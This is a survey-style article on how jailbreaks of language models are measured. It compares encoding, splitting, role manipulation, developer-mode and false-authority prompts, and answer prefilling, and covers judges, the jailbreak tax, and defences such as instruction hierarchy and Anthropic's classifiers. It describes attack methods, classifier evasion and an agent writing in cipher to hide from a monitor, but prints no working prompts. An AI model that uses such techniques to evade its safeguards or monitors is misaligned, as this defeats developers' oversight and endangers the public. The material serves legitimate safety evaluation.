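Some of the low success rates for encoding and splitting come from models that could not follow the request. In tests by Wei and colleagues, splitting and Base64 each succeeded on 34% of 32 requests to GPT-4, but the model gave unclear responses to 9 of the split requests and none of the Base64 ones. Among the clear responses, splitting succeeded 11 times out of 23, or 48%. Maple and colleagues suggest that encoding rates in their benchmark may also be low because the models were not capable enough to follow the requests. If so, those rates are a poor guide to how a more capable model would behave.

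Old prompts also become less effective as developers respond to them. Xu and colleagues found that GPTFuzzer succeeded on at least 85% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and DeepSeek-V3, but on 9% or fewer to o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They attribute the lower rates to training that teaches newer models to reason about safety before answering, and to more extensive testing by people who try to break the models. They concluded from two extra experiments that the newer models had not simply learned the HarmBench requests, which had been public since early 2024.

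Age alone is a poor explanation, though. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 3 235B both came out in 2025 and still gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests under the same attack. A single test also cannot distinguish a model that resists role manipulation in general from one that recognises a few famous prompts, since the published prompt fails against both. Shen and colleagues could tell the difference for GPT-3.5 because they reworded the prompts that had stopped working. None of the four comparisons did this for every family.

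The results might also change if the attacker could continue the conversation. At Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026, *Proprietary Problems*) tested leading closed models with both single messages and longer conversations. Combining the two tests gave a different ranking of the models from either test alone. The order of the attack families could shift in the same way, though the study ranked only models. On GPT-4o, Yang and colleagues' splitting attack worked about six times as often when they sent the pieces in separate messages, enough to move splitting from near the bottom of most of these rankings to near the top.

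## Whether a counted success gives the attacker a useful answer

Researchers have counted three different things as a successful jailbreak: an answer that isn't a refusal, an on-topic attempt at an answer, and an answer that would help someone carry out the forbidden task. The choice of definition matters a lot for encoding attacks, because a model that misreads an encoded request may neither refuse nor help.

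### One answer under three definitions

Suppose the model that must not explain magic tricks is playing an old magician, and the user asks how to saw a person in half. It replies: "Ah, my apprentice! Find a sturdy box, a shiny saw and a brave assistant. Close the lid, saw through the middle, and let misdirection do the rest."

This reply attempts to explain the trick instead of refusing, but it leaves out how the magician's assistant avoids the saw, which is the whole secret. If the same prompt produced an equally empty answer to each of 100 questions about tricks, its success rate would be 100% when counting non-refusals or on-topic attempts, and 0% when counting useful answers. A reply that just translated the question into French would count only as a non-refusal.

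The success rates in earlier sections are based on different definitions of success. Yu and colleagues used the loosest of these, Deng and colleagues the middle one, and Huang, Li and Tang one close to the strictest.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how far real success rates diverge. They tried eight attacks on three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the same 50 harmful requests, and scored the answers with three judges. One judge only checked for common refusal phrases, another was a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers, and the third was a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the three models.

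| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Specific and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Suffix found by machine search | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| None | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation, a form of encoding, ranked first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 answers selected for one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Nested fiction, a form of role manipulation, did much better than translation when an answer had to be specific and convincing, even though it had one attempt per request and translation had four, one in each language.

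The models were small and may have understood little Zulu or Guarani, so a larger model might give better answers. The result for persuasion is also less certain, because the same language model wrote the persuasive prompts and judged the answers. No judge was consistently stricter than another, although the classifier rejected every answer to the nested fiction, including many that the language model accepted.

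### StrongREJECT

*A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) began with a similar doubt about translation. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 for requests in Scots Gaelic, and its example was the opening of what looked like instructions for a bomb. When Souly and colleagues repeated the request, the answers began in much the same way but continued with vague advice, such as gathering materials and testing the result.

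They built a test called StrongREJECT, with 313 requests in six categories, including violence, disinformation and non-violent crime. They chose requests that leading models refused when asked plainly, and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. A language model decides whether each answer is a refusal, then rates it from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

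score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The old magician's answer might get 2 for being specific and 3 for being convincing. These become 0.25 and 0.5, for a score of 0.375. Nguyen and colleagues required more than 0.5, so they would have counted it as a failure. An average StrongREJECT score is not a success rate, since an average of 0.4 could come from a few excellent answers or many mediocre ones.

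To check the scores, five people rated 1,361 answers produced with 17 jailbreaks and four models. The table compares several automated judges with the median human rating. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

| Judge | Average bias | Average error | Match with human ranking |
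|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4, rating harmfulness | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.85 |

Searching for refusal phrases overstated the average jailbreak's score by nearly half the scale. It also tended to rank worse jailbreaks above better ones.

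Souly and colleagues then tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Most scored well below the success rates their inventors reported. The two best attacks use a second language model to rewrite the request. One uses persuasion, and the other revises the wording until the target gives a useful answer. Suffixes found by machine search worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on the two newer models. No single jailbreak averaged more than 0.74 on GPT-4o, but an attacker who could pick the best one for each request would have averaged 0.95.

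The researchers thought the rates were inflated because jailbreaks also make models less capable. To test this, they gave the jailbreak prompts to Dolphin, a model trained to answer everything, so any drop in its scores had to come from worse answers rather than refusals. They also used the jailbreaks to ask GPT-4o 171 harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that prevented the most refusals tended to produce the worst answers. Unusual encodings seemed especially damaging.

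Part of that pattern may come from how the researchers counted refusals in these tests. They searched for refusal phrases, which a confused model rarely uses, so a prompt that only garbled the answers would look very effective at preventing refusals. The tests show that many jailbreaks damage answers, but they don't show that overcoming a refusal necessarily damages the answer.

### How the judging model changes the result

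The same judging instructions can produce different results when a different language model follows them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JailMeter*, counting a jailbreak as successful only if the model understands the request and answers it completely. They applied 11 jailbreaks to 60 harmful requests, collected GPT-4o mini's answers, discarded those with refusal phrases and labelled 330 of the rest by hand. Only 73 of these (22%) were successes, whereas a search for refusal phrases would have counted all 330.

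Their own judge, JailMeter, divides an answer into pieces, keeps those that bear on the request, and revises the selection before deciding. This removes in-character remarks and other distractions. The table compares it with three existing sets of judging instructions, all followed by GPT-4o mini. The success rates come from the published error figures.

| Judge | Success rate it would report | Real successes it found | Share of its successes that were real |
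|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | 92% | 98.6% | 23.6% |
| HarmBench instructions | 34% | 80.8% | 52.7% |
| JailMeter | 22% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 8% | 25.7% | 69.2% |

The same answers could therefore support a success rate of 8% or 92%. StrongREJECT did much worse here than in its original evaluation, partly because this set left out easy refusals and used a different definition of success. JailMeter had an advantage because its designers also wrote the definition used for the labels.

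A stronger judging model did not reliably help. The HarmBench instructions worked better as the model improved from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1, but with StrongREJECT's instructions, GPT-5.1 did not identify a single real success. Huang, Zhang and colleagues think a more capable model applies a strict rule more strictly and a loose rule more loosely. JailMeter was 97.3% accurate with GPT-4o mini but 91.2% with the larger GPT-4o. Upgrading a benchmark's judge could therefore change the safety results it reports even when the tested models have not changed.

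When the researchers retested the 11 jailbreaks, some succeeded much less often than the original papers reported. These were typically attacks that restate, split up or repeatedly revise the request, which often led the model to answer a slightly different question. High published success rates for splitting may therefore include answers to questions the attacker didn't ask.

Role manipulation can also make a judge undercount successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that harmless text placed around a harmful answer changed the verdicts of language-model judges 57% to 100% of the time. A one-sentence refusal at the start was often enough. Some role and instruction prompts ask for this kind of text, such as a warning or theatrical introduction, so a poor judge could miss successes that a human would notice.

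Encoding creates a different problem because it can make answers harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges often did little better than chance when attacks distorted the answers. Maple and colleagues warned that a judge's overall accuracy can hide such weaknesses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems each produce harmful answers half the time. A judge that is 80% accurate on both reports a rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because its errors are more often missed harmful answers for the first system and wrongly flagged harmless answers for the second.

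### Luck and repeated attempts

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, for models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the share of refuse-or-answer decisions that changed between repeats rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. A single test agreed with the result of several tests 92.5% of the time. Small differences between attacks could easily disappear in a second run.

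Repeating a harmful request can also produce successes that look like the effect of a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B 50 harmful requests in their original wording, 100 times each. A single attempt produced no successes under any judge. After 100 attempts, every request had at least one answer without a refusal phrase, and half had one that the language-model judge rated as specific and convincing. If every request had the same chance of success, a 0.7% chance per attempt would be enough for about half to succeed within 100 attempts (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰). One of the researchers read the answers and put the success rate at about 42%.

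Chouldechova and colleagues got a similar result by asking 160 supposedly forbidden questions of Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a very high temperature. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the questions. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts. But the two studies used different judges, and some of the questions were not harmful, including one about how adult websites charge for subscriptions.

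They also found a published comparison in which one attack had an 89% success rate and another had 31%. The first figure counted the best of 392 answers to each request, and the second counted a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. To show that an attack improves on the plain request, researchers need to give both the same number of attempts.

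Choosing the best version of an attack has much the same effect as choosing the best answer. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a measure of how unrepresentative the best version is:

(best success rate − average success rate)/best success rate.

The measure is 0 when all versions work equally well and close to 1 when only one works. For the 55 community prompts that Shen and colleagues tried on GPT-3.5, it would have been 0.31 in March 2023 and 0.78 after OpenAI's November patch, so the best prompt's performance had become a much poorer guide to how well the others worked.

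### The jailbreak tax

Even a careful judge may not know whether an answer is correct. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to answers that are specific and convincing, so a wrong answer can score well. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Jailbreak Tax* by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions about biology or mathematics, used jailbreaks to get answers, and checked whether the answers were right.

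The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses under the attack:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak)/normal accuracy.

The accuracy under the jailbreak includes only questions the model answered, so the tax measures answer quality separately from the refusal rate. For example, Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems right. Under PAIR, the attack in which a second model keeps revising the request, the tax was about 91%, so its accuracy fell to around 8%.

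An instruction in the system message that cancelled the ban on answering did not reduce the model's accuracy, and a long series of example answers reduced it only a little. On the hardest mathematics problems, translation and another rewriting attack each reduced accuracy by more than 40%, and PAIR reduced it by more than 80%. There was no clear relationship between how often an attack got an answer and how good the answer was.

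PAIR was also one of the two best attacks in StrongREJECT. The two results are compatible, because a rewritten request can produce a detailed, persuasive response that is wrong or answers a changed question. Mathematics problems are especially sensitive to rewriting, since losing one number can ruin the answer.

The method depends on refusals the researchers created, which may be easier to remove than those from real safety training. To test real refusals, they reworded mathematics problems to be about bombs or drugs and gave them to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two rewriting attacks got past more than 99% of its refusals, but accuracy was up to 26% lower than on similar problems about unicorns and potions.

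Nikolić and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the jailbreak tax was about the same for the larger ones. This suggested that defenders might be able to rely on jailbreaks making even very capable models less useful.

### The tax on newer models

Anthropic researchers reached a different conclusion in May 2026. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, they tested the 28 jailbreaks mentioned earlier, 19 of which used ciphers, on five Claude models. They used questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks in graduate-level science, hazardous biology, virology, laboratory procedures and gene cloning. They phrased the questions in ten ways, such as asking for an explanation or telling the model to decode the text first, and kept the best result for each jailbreak and benchmark. They did the same for the questions without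 a jailbreak.

The team calculated the relative loss with the jailbreak tax formula. Unlike Nikolić and colleagues, they measured accuracy over all questions, so a refusal or unreadable answer counted as wrong. The table averages the published results over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy, no jailbreak | Accuracy, jailbroken | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
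| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

Most of the remaining loss at maximum thinking came from the cloning questions, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four benchmarks, the relative loss averaged about 3.5%. Even with a jailbreak, this version of Opus 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 without one on every benchmark.

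The loss of accuracy also depended on the kind of attack. Role and instruction manipulation reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy considerably, but from Sonnet 4 upward the loss was in single digits. Complex ciphers lowered accuracy more, and the loss shrank gradually from one model to the next. Simple codes such as Base64 and Morse had almost no effect on the stronger models, while a few elaborate ciphers remained difficult for all of them.

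How well a model can read the encoded text explains much of this difference. In three models' answers to the graduate-level science questions, accuracy correlated closely with whether the model had decoded the text correctly (*r* = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Longer prompts also tended to reduce accuracy more, for ciphers and for other attacks.

Encoding has therefore made answers less accurate, but this loss is shrinking as models get better at reading encoded text. Role and instruction manipulation reduced accuracy less from the start because the question usually stayed in plain language. With better models, it has lost some of this advantage, one of its main ones over encoding. The study gives no separate figure for splitting, since the few prompts that broke up a request also encoded it.

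The contrast with the Llama results probably comes from the choice of attacks. A cipher keeps all the information in a question, so a more capable model can recover it. When another model rewrites the question, it may lose some of the information, and a larger model cannot restore it. The Llama models also belonged to one generation, while the Claude models differed in more than size.

The Anthropic results may understate the loss for an ordinary attacker. Choosing the best of ten ways to ask requires knowing the right answers, and a novice would not know them. The two-message versions also gave the answer options in plain text, which could help a model that had misread part of an encoded question. All the models came from one company, and the questions were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones.

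If a model has a safeguard classifier, an attacker must evade the classifier as well as preserve the model's accuracy. The researchers used each of 28 jailbreaks to send 25 harmful biology requests through the classifier protecting Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Only one jailbreak combined a high rate of evasion with a low loss of accuracy on all three models. Its requests got through 92% to 100% of the time, and the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy. The closest alternative reached 84% evasion on two models, with a loss of 10% to 14%. Some complex ciphers got through 52% to 92% of the time, but the models lost about a third of their accuracy. Most other attacks were nearly always blocked. An exchange could also pass the classifier because the model had misread the request, so evasion did not guarantee a useful answer.

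In a preliminary test, jailbreaks lowered a model's scores more on long tasks than on single questions. The model, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals, worked as a research agent on 30 biology tasks, using tools and delegating work to other agents. Its scores fell by an average of 40% across nine jailbreaks, compared with 8% to 15% on single questions. One simple cipher lowered scores by only 1.7%, but every other attack, including those without ciphers, lowered them by at least 10%. When told to write in cipher, the agent also kept reverting to plain text, which a monitor could have read. This happened in about a quarter to three quarters of its messages, depending on the cipher.

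## Tests of defences and deployed systems

Testing a defence also gives evidence about how an attack works. For example, if training a model against persona prompts stops those prompts but not ciphers, the two attacks probably exploit different weaknesses.

### Training against role-play

Claude v1.3 was an early example of a model trained to resist role-based jailbreaks. In May 2023, Wei and colleagues tested it on 32 requests, using four popular role-based prompts from Jailbreak Chat. Three of the prompts got no harmful answers, and the fourth, a developer-mode script, got three harmful answers. On GPT-4, three of the four prompts succeeded at least half the time.

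The researchers also put a harmless question, with the answer "unicorn", inside each of the four prompts, two of which used an openly immoral character and two a developer-mode script. GPT-4 answered it under all four, although it had answered none of the 32 harmful requests under one of the immoral characters. A model can therefore refuse harmful requests made in character without rejecting the character itself. Claude answered the harmless question under the developer-mode scripts but not under the immoral characters. It apparently reacted to the character as well as the request, although one question is not enough to estimate how often it would have refused harmless role-play.

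Against several other attacks, Claude was no safer than GPT-4. Hiding the request among unrelated tasks succeeded on 47% of requests to Claude and 44% to GPT-4. Adding rules about punctuation and word length succeeded on 25% and 22%. At least one of the team's attacks worked on every request. On the larger set of 317 requests, an attacker trying only two prompts, both combining Base64 with added instructions, would have got a harmful answer from Claude 99% of the time. Wei and colleagues concluded that training against particular attacks was not enough.

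Role-play still gets past some systems. *AI 세이프가드*, a series in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, described a demonstration in which an AI refused to explain how to attack a city's water-supply control systems (정, 2026). The AI began to help after a short added instruction to answer as an actor playing a part. One demonstration does not show how often this works, but the instruction was much simpler than the scripts of 2023.

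### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to decide whose instructions to follow. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the system message above the user's messages, and the user's messages above third-party text such as web pages and the output of software tools. They generated training examples that taught the model to follow lower-ranked instructions when these were compatible with the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise to answer as if it had never received them. This training made GPT-3.5 more resistant to jailbreaks, even though the examples contained none.

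In the magician example, if the system message forbade explaining tricks, a model trained this way could still play the old magician but should not give away the secret. The ranking helps less with an encoded question, because the model must first recognise that the ban covers it.

Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the ranking often fails. Policy Puppetry got past models' refusals by disguising a user's message as a set of rules, and Ye and colleagues' attack did so by disguising part of a user's message as the model's own reasoning. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study by the nonprofit FAR.AI, that models sometimes treat tool output as more authoritative than the user, reversing the intended order.

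The clearest failure comes from another FAR.AI test. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. One was a user message that simulated a developer test mode with no restrictions. It succeeded on every request, although a model that ranked instructions properly should ignore such a claim.

A second attack, which used both the system message and the user's message, claimed a privileged identity with special authorisation and succeeded 99.6% of the time. Ranking the system message first cannot stop this attack, because anyone who uses a model directly through its API can usually write the system message. The model also has to rank its built-in safety rules above the system message.

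Timm and colleagues recommend training that prevents users from turning off safety behaviour, changing the model's role, suppressing refusals or authorising restricted content. These are most of the things that role and instruction manipulation try to do. Timm and colleagues also recommend teaching models to reason explicitly about conflicting instructions before answering.

Wallace and colleagues compared the same model before and after hierarchy training, but none of these later studies did. The later studies show that models still obey text they should ignore, but not how much the training helps. DeepSeek may also have put less work into this kind of training than other developers.

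### Safeguard classifiers

A separate classifier can block a harmful exchange even after a role or false rule has led the main model to answer. Sharma and colleagues trained Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers using a written "constitution", which lists kinds of content to block and kinds to allow. Language models generated training examples from the constitution, and the researchers then varied these examples and added large collections of harmless text. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the constitution and generate new examples.

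The company offered outsiders up to $15,000 to break a prototype. It gave them ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the same method got detailed answers to all ten. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, nobody found one. Under this strict definition, a jailbreak that got answers to eight of the ten questions would not have counted, although it would meet the 75% threshold that FAR.AI later used.

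The prototype was also too strict to release because it refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. On ordinary traffic, the new version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in 260 requests, and used 23.7% more computing power.

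People then attacked the new, more practical version in a public challenge in February 2025. Four participants got through all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. The challenge lasted about a week, whereas the earlier bounty had run for about two months without a universal jailbreak. The challenge and the bounty used different questions and participants, so the comparison is rough. Still, the challenge revealed a weakness that the test with machine-written prompts had not.

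*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's successor system, which makes three main changes. The first is an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the conversation, to catch answers that look harmless on their own. For example, a user and a model might agree to call a magician's saw a spoon and his box a teapot. A classifier that reads only the answer would get a text about spoons and teapots, but the exchange classifier also gets the agreement about what the words mean. This should help against encoding and splitting, which often leave the harmful meaning spread across the question and the answer.

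The second change is to screen all traffic with a check that uses little compute and send only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. The third is a set of probes that read the main model's activations. Because a probe draws on the main model's own processing of a request, it may still help when the request is in a code that a weaker filter cannot decode. Timm and colleagues also recommend such probes and think they can be harder to evade than text-only filters.

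| | 2025 classifiers | 2026 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| What the output check reads | The answer | The answer and the conversation |
| Hours of human attacks | More than 3,000, on the prototype | More than 1,700 |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points added | 0.05% |
| Computing cost | 23.7% added | One-fortieth of the cost of using the exchange classifier alone |

Anthropic reported that about 198,000 attempts on the 2026 system yielded one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. However, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that automated searches have since produced universal jailbreaks that get past the company's deployed classifiers.

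### How long an expert needs

A test that reports only whether someone found a universal jailbreak cannot show gradual progress. The UK AI Security Institute also measures how long its experts take to find one. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. For biological misuse, the time rose from about 10 minutes on the first model to more than seven hours on the second. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

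The comparison covers only two models and one kind of misuse. Seven hours is long enough to deter casual users, though not long for a determined attacker, and a company that monitors its accounts could notice repeated attempts in that time.

Some models help with certain dangerous tasks without a jailbreak, so a universal jailbreak adds little for those tasks. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder reported that the model's safeguards did not block offensive cyber operations or the development of exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). Kimi K3 helped with both without objecting.

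### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI made the most direct comparison of leading commercial systems in July 2026. Timm and colleagues tested four systems for misuse in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one area.

The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources. Twenty-three, such as a fictional document for the model to complete, could carry a request on their own. Another 21 added pressure, for example through a persona, false authority or a ban on refusing. Seventeen changed the form of the text, by encoding it or turning it into an image, and six were follow-up messages. The 67 techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations.

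The researchers tested 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. They first tried each on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 more, and if it worked on at least half of those, on the full set of 72. This saved a lot of testing and should have discarded few good jailbreaks, since one with a 75% chance of success on each request would fail the first round only about 3% of the time.

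| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert ones were universal in at least one area. The expert did not tailor the combinations to any model, so an experienced attacker could probably have broken Grok within a few tries. Experience mattered even more on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the share rose from 1.8% to 46%. But the expert mostly improved attacks in areas that random search had already shown to be weak. Many of the expert jailbreaks worked in three or more areas, while the random ones usually worked in only one.

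The dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. According to the organisation's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), they measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price. For the two systems that withstood the attacks, the figure is a statistical lower limit. If 0.3% of combinations were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). With 100 million combinations, 0.3% would be 300,000 working jailbreaks.

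Timm and colleagues also excluded adaptive attacks, which revise a prompt in response to what the target does, although they acknowledge that these can work especially well against the strongest systems. Some of the tested attacks continued with a second message, but its text was fixed in advance. The result for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore shows that combining well-known techniques was not enough, but a skilled person who kept trying might still succeed.

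Three automated checks judged the answers. An answer had to comply with the request, stay relevant to it and contain at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the checks wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes. If those error rates applied to every jailbreak, one with a true success rate of *p* would score

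0.764*p* + 0.023(1 − *p*).

A jailbreak would then need to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%, so the real number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows.

The problem is worst in biology, where the checks missed about a third of the successes, so a jailbreak that always worked might score only 67% and not count as universal. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. Finding none is only weak evidence that Grok 4.5 is safe in this area, although the checks must miss fewer answers from at least some strong jailbreaks, since ten passed on Grok 4.3. In the other four areas, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more.

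Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest systems' resistance to jailbreaks to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers with ChatGPT Agent two months later. The explanation is plausible, but FAR.AI tested each system from outside and could not switch off one layer at a time to test it. FAR.AI also withheld details of the jailbreaks that worked, so the results do not show whether role manipulation, encoding or another family of attacks worked best.

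The test used only harmful requests, so it does not measure how often each system refuses harmless ones. Some of Fable 5's robustness may come from blocking legitimate users' requests, since its cybersecurity classifiers include a safety margin. A newer index, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines tests of harmful and harmless requests with a test of whether refusals hold under common attacks.

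Two other companies' tests give some support to FAR.AI's ranking. F5 (2026), which sells security products, ranked Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last in August. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests newer models with attacks of one or several messages. For chemical weapons, it gives a single attempt a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one break after about 49 tries on the first model and 12 on the second. But one break may unlock only one answer, so these rates do not show how hard it is to find a master key.

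### Reused text on open-weight models

FAR.AI expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly on the leaderboard's commercial systems, because companies block prompts that circulate widely, so it adapted the ideas behind them. But the developer-mode prompt that worked every time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was a public jailbreak written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and Struppek and colleagues used it unchanged.

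The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused all of them when asked plainly, but the three attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area.

| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must be able to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public developer-mode prompt | 100% | 15 minutes | User's message |
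| False identity with special authorisation | 99.6% | 45 minutes | User's message and system message |
| False safety check at the start of the answer | 99.6% | 150 minutes | Both of these and the start of the answer |

All three attacks give the model false information about its rules or its own decisions, and none depends on a cipher. The easiest was also the most successful. Struppek and colleagues report that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so there was almost no jailbreak tax.

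The post does not report how many requests the team used or how it judged the answers, but a 99.6% success rate suggests at least about 220 requests. FAR.AI's later work offers some practical confirmation. The team used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write the test requests for its leaderboard, and the model produced detailed harmful requests and answers.

In the third attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. The model does not need to comply with a request for an agreeable opening, as it did when Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported a similar result on a newer open-weight model. That model gave harmful help on 0.3% of plain requests, but on up to 99.4% when the researchers began each answer with the same short text.

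That text is a master key because it works across requests, but an attacker can use it only where the software lets someone other than the model write the start of the answer. A company can remove this option from a service it hosts, but not from copies of a model that people run themselves.

### Why DeepSeek looked robust in another test

The MLCommons benchmark appears to contradict FAR.AI. Maple and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave fewer improper answers under attack than when asked plainly. The two tests differed in almost every important respect:

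| | FAR.AI | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism | Eleven kinds of harm, including defamation and copyright |
| Plain requests | All refused | More improper answers than under attack |
| Attacks | Three chosen to break this model | Eleven fixed attacks, the same for every model |
| Result | Best and worst attacks both near 100% | Average over all eleven attacks |

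The choice of requests explains part of the difference. DeepSeek refused all of FAR.AI's plain requests, so its rate of harmful answers started at zero and attacks could not lower it. MLCommons chose requests that at least two models had already answered improperly, so attacks could lower the rate.

Across all eight models in the MLCommons test, the share of improper answers about indiscriminate weapons, one of the kinds of harm closest to FAR.AI's requests, rose from 3.65% to 17.85% under attack. An average over eleven kinds of harm can therefore hide a large increase in one of them. Maple and colleagues did not publish the weapons figures for DeepSeek alone.

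Averaging over attacks can hide even more. Suppose a model gives improper answers to 12% of plain requests. It recognises ten well-known attacks and answers improperly only 2% of the time under each, but an eleventh attack always works. Its average rate under attack is then

(10 × 2% + 100%)/11 = 10.9%.

The model would look slightly safer under attack than when asked directly, even though the attacker has a perfect master key. FAR.AI measured the danger from the best attacks it had, while MLCommons measured the average effect of a fixed set.

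DeepSeek may well have recognised many of the attacks in that set. Some were several years old, and Maple and colleagues warn that developers can train a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. The researchers had also used an older DeepSeek model, R1, when choosing the settings for their attacks, so a DeepSeek model had influenced the attacks' design.

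The other two explanations are less convincing. The first is that MLCommons allowed only a single user message, while two of FAR.AI's attacks needed more access. But the public developer-mode prompt needed only a user message and still worked every time. The second is error by the MLCommons judge, which could have raised the rate for plain requests or lowered it under attack, but could not have caused FAR.AI's results.

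A third test, by the cloud company Ubicloud, showed a pattern like the one in MLCommons. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 93.5 out of 100 against two standard jailbreaks and 84.42 for refusing plain harmful requests. The two scores came from different sets of requests, so they do not prove that the jailbreaks made the model safer, but they make it less likely that the MLCommons result was an artifact of its judge.

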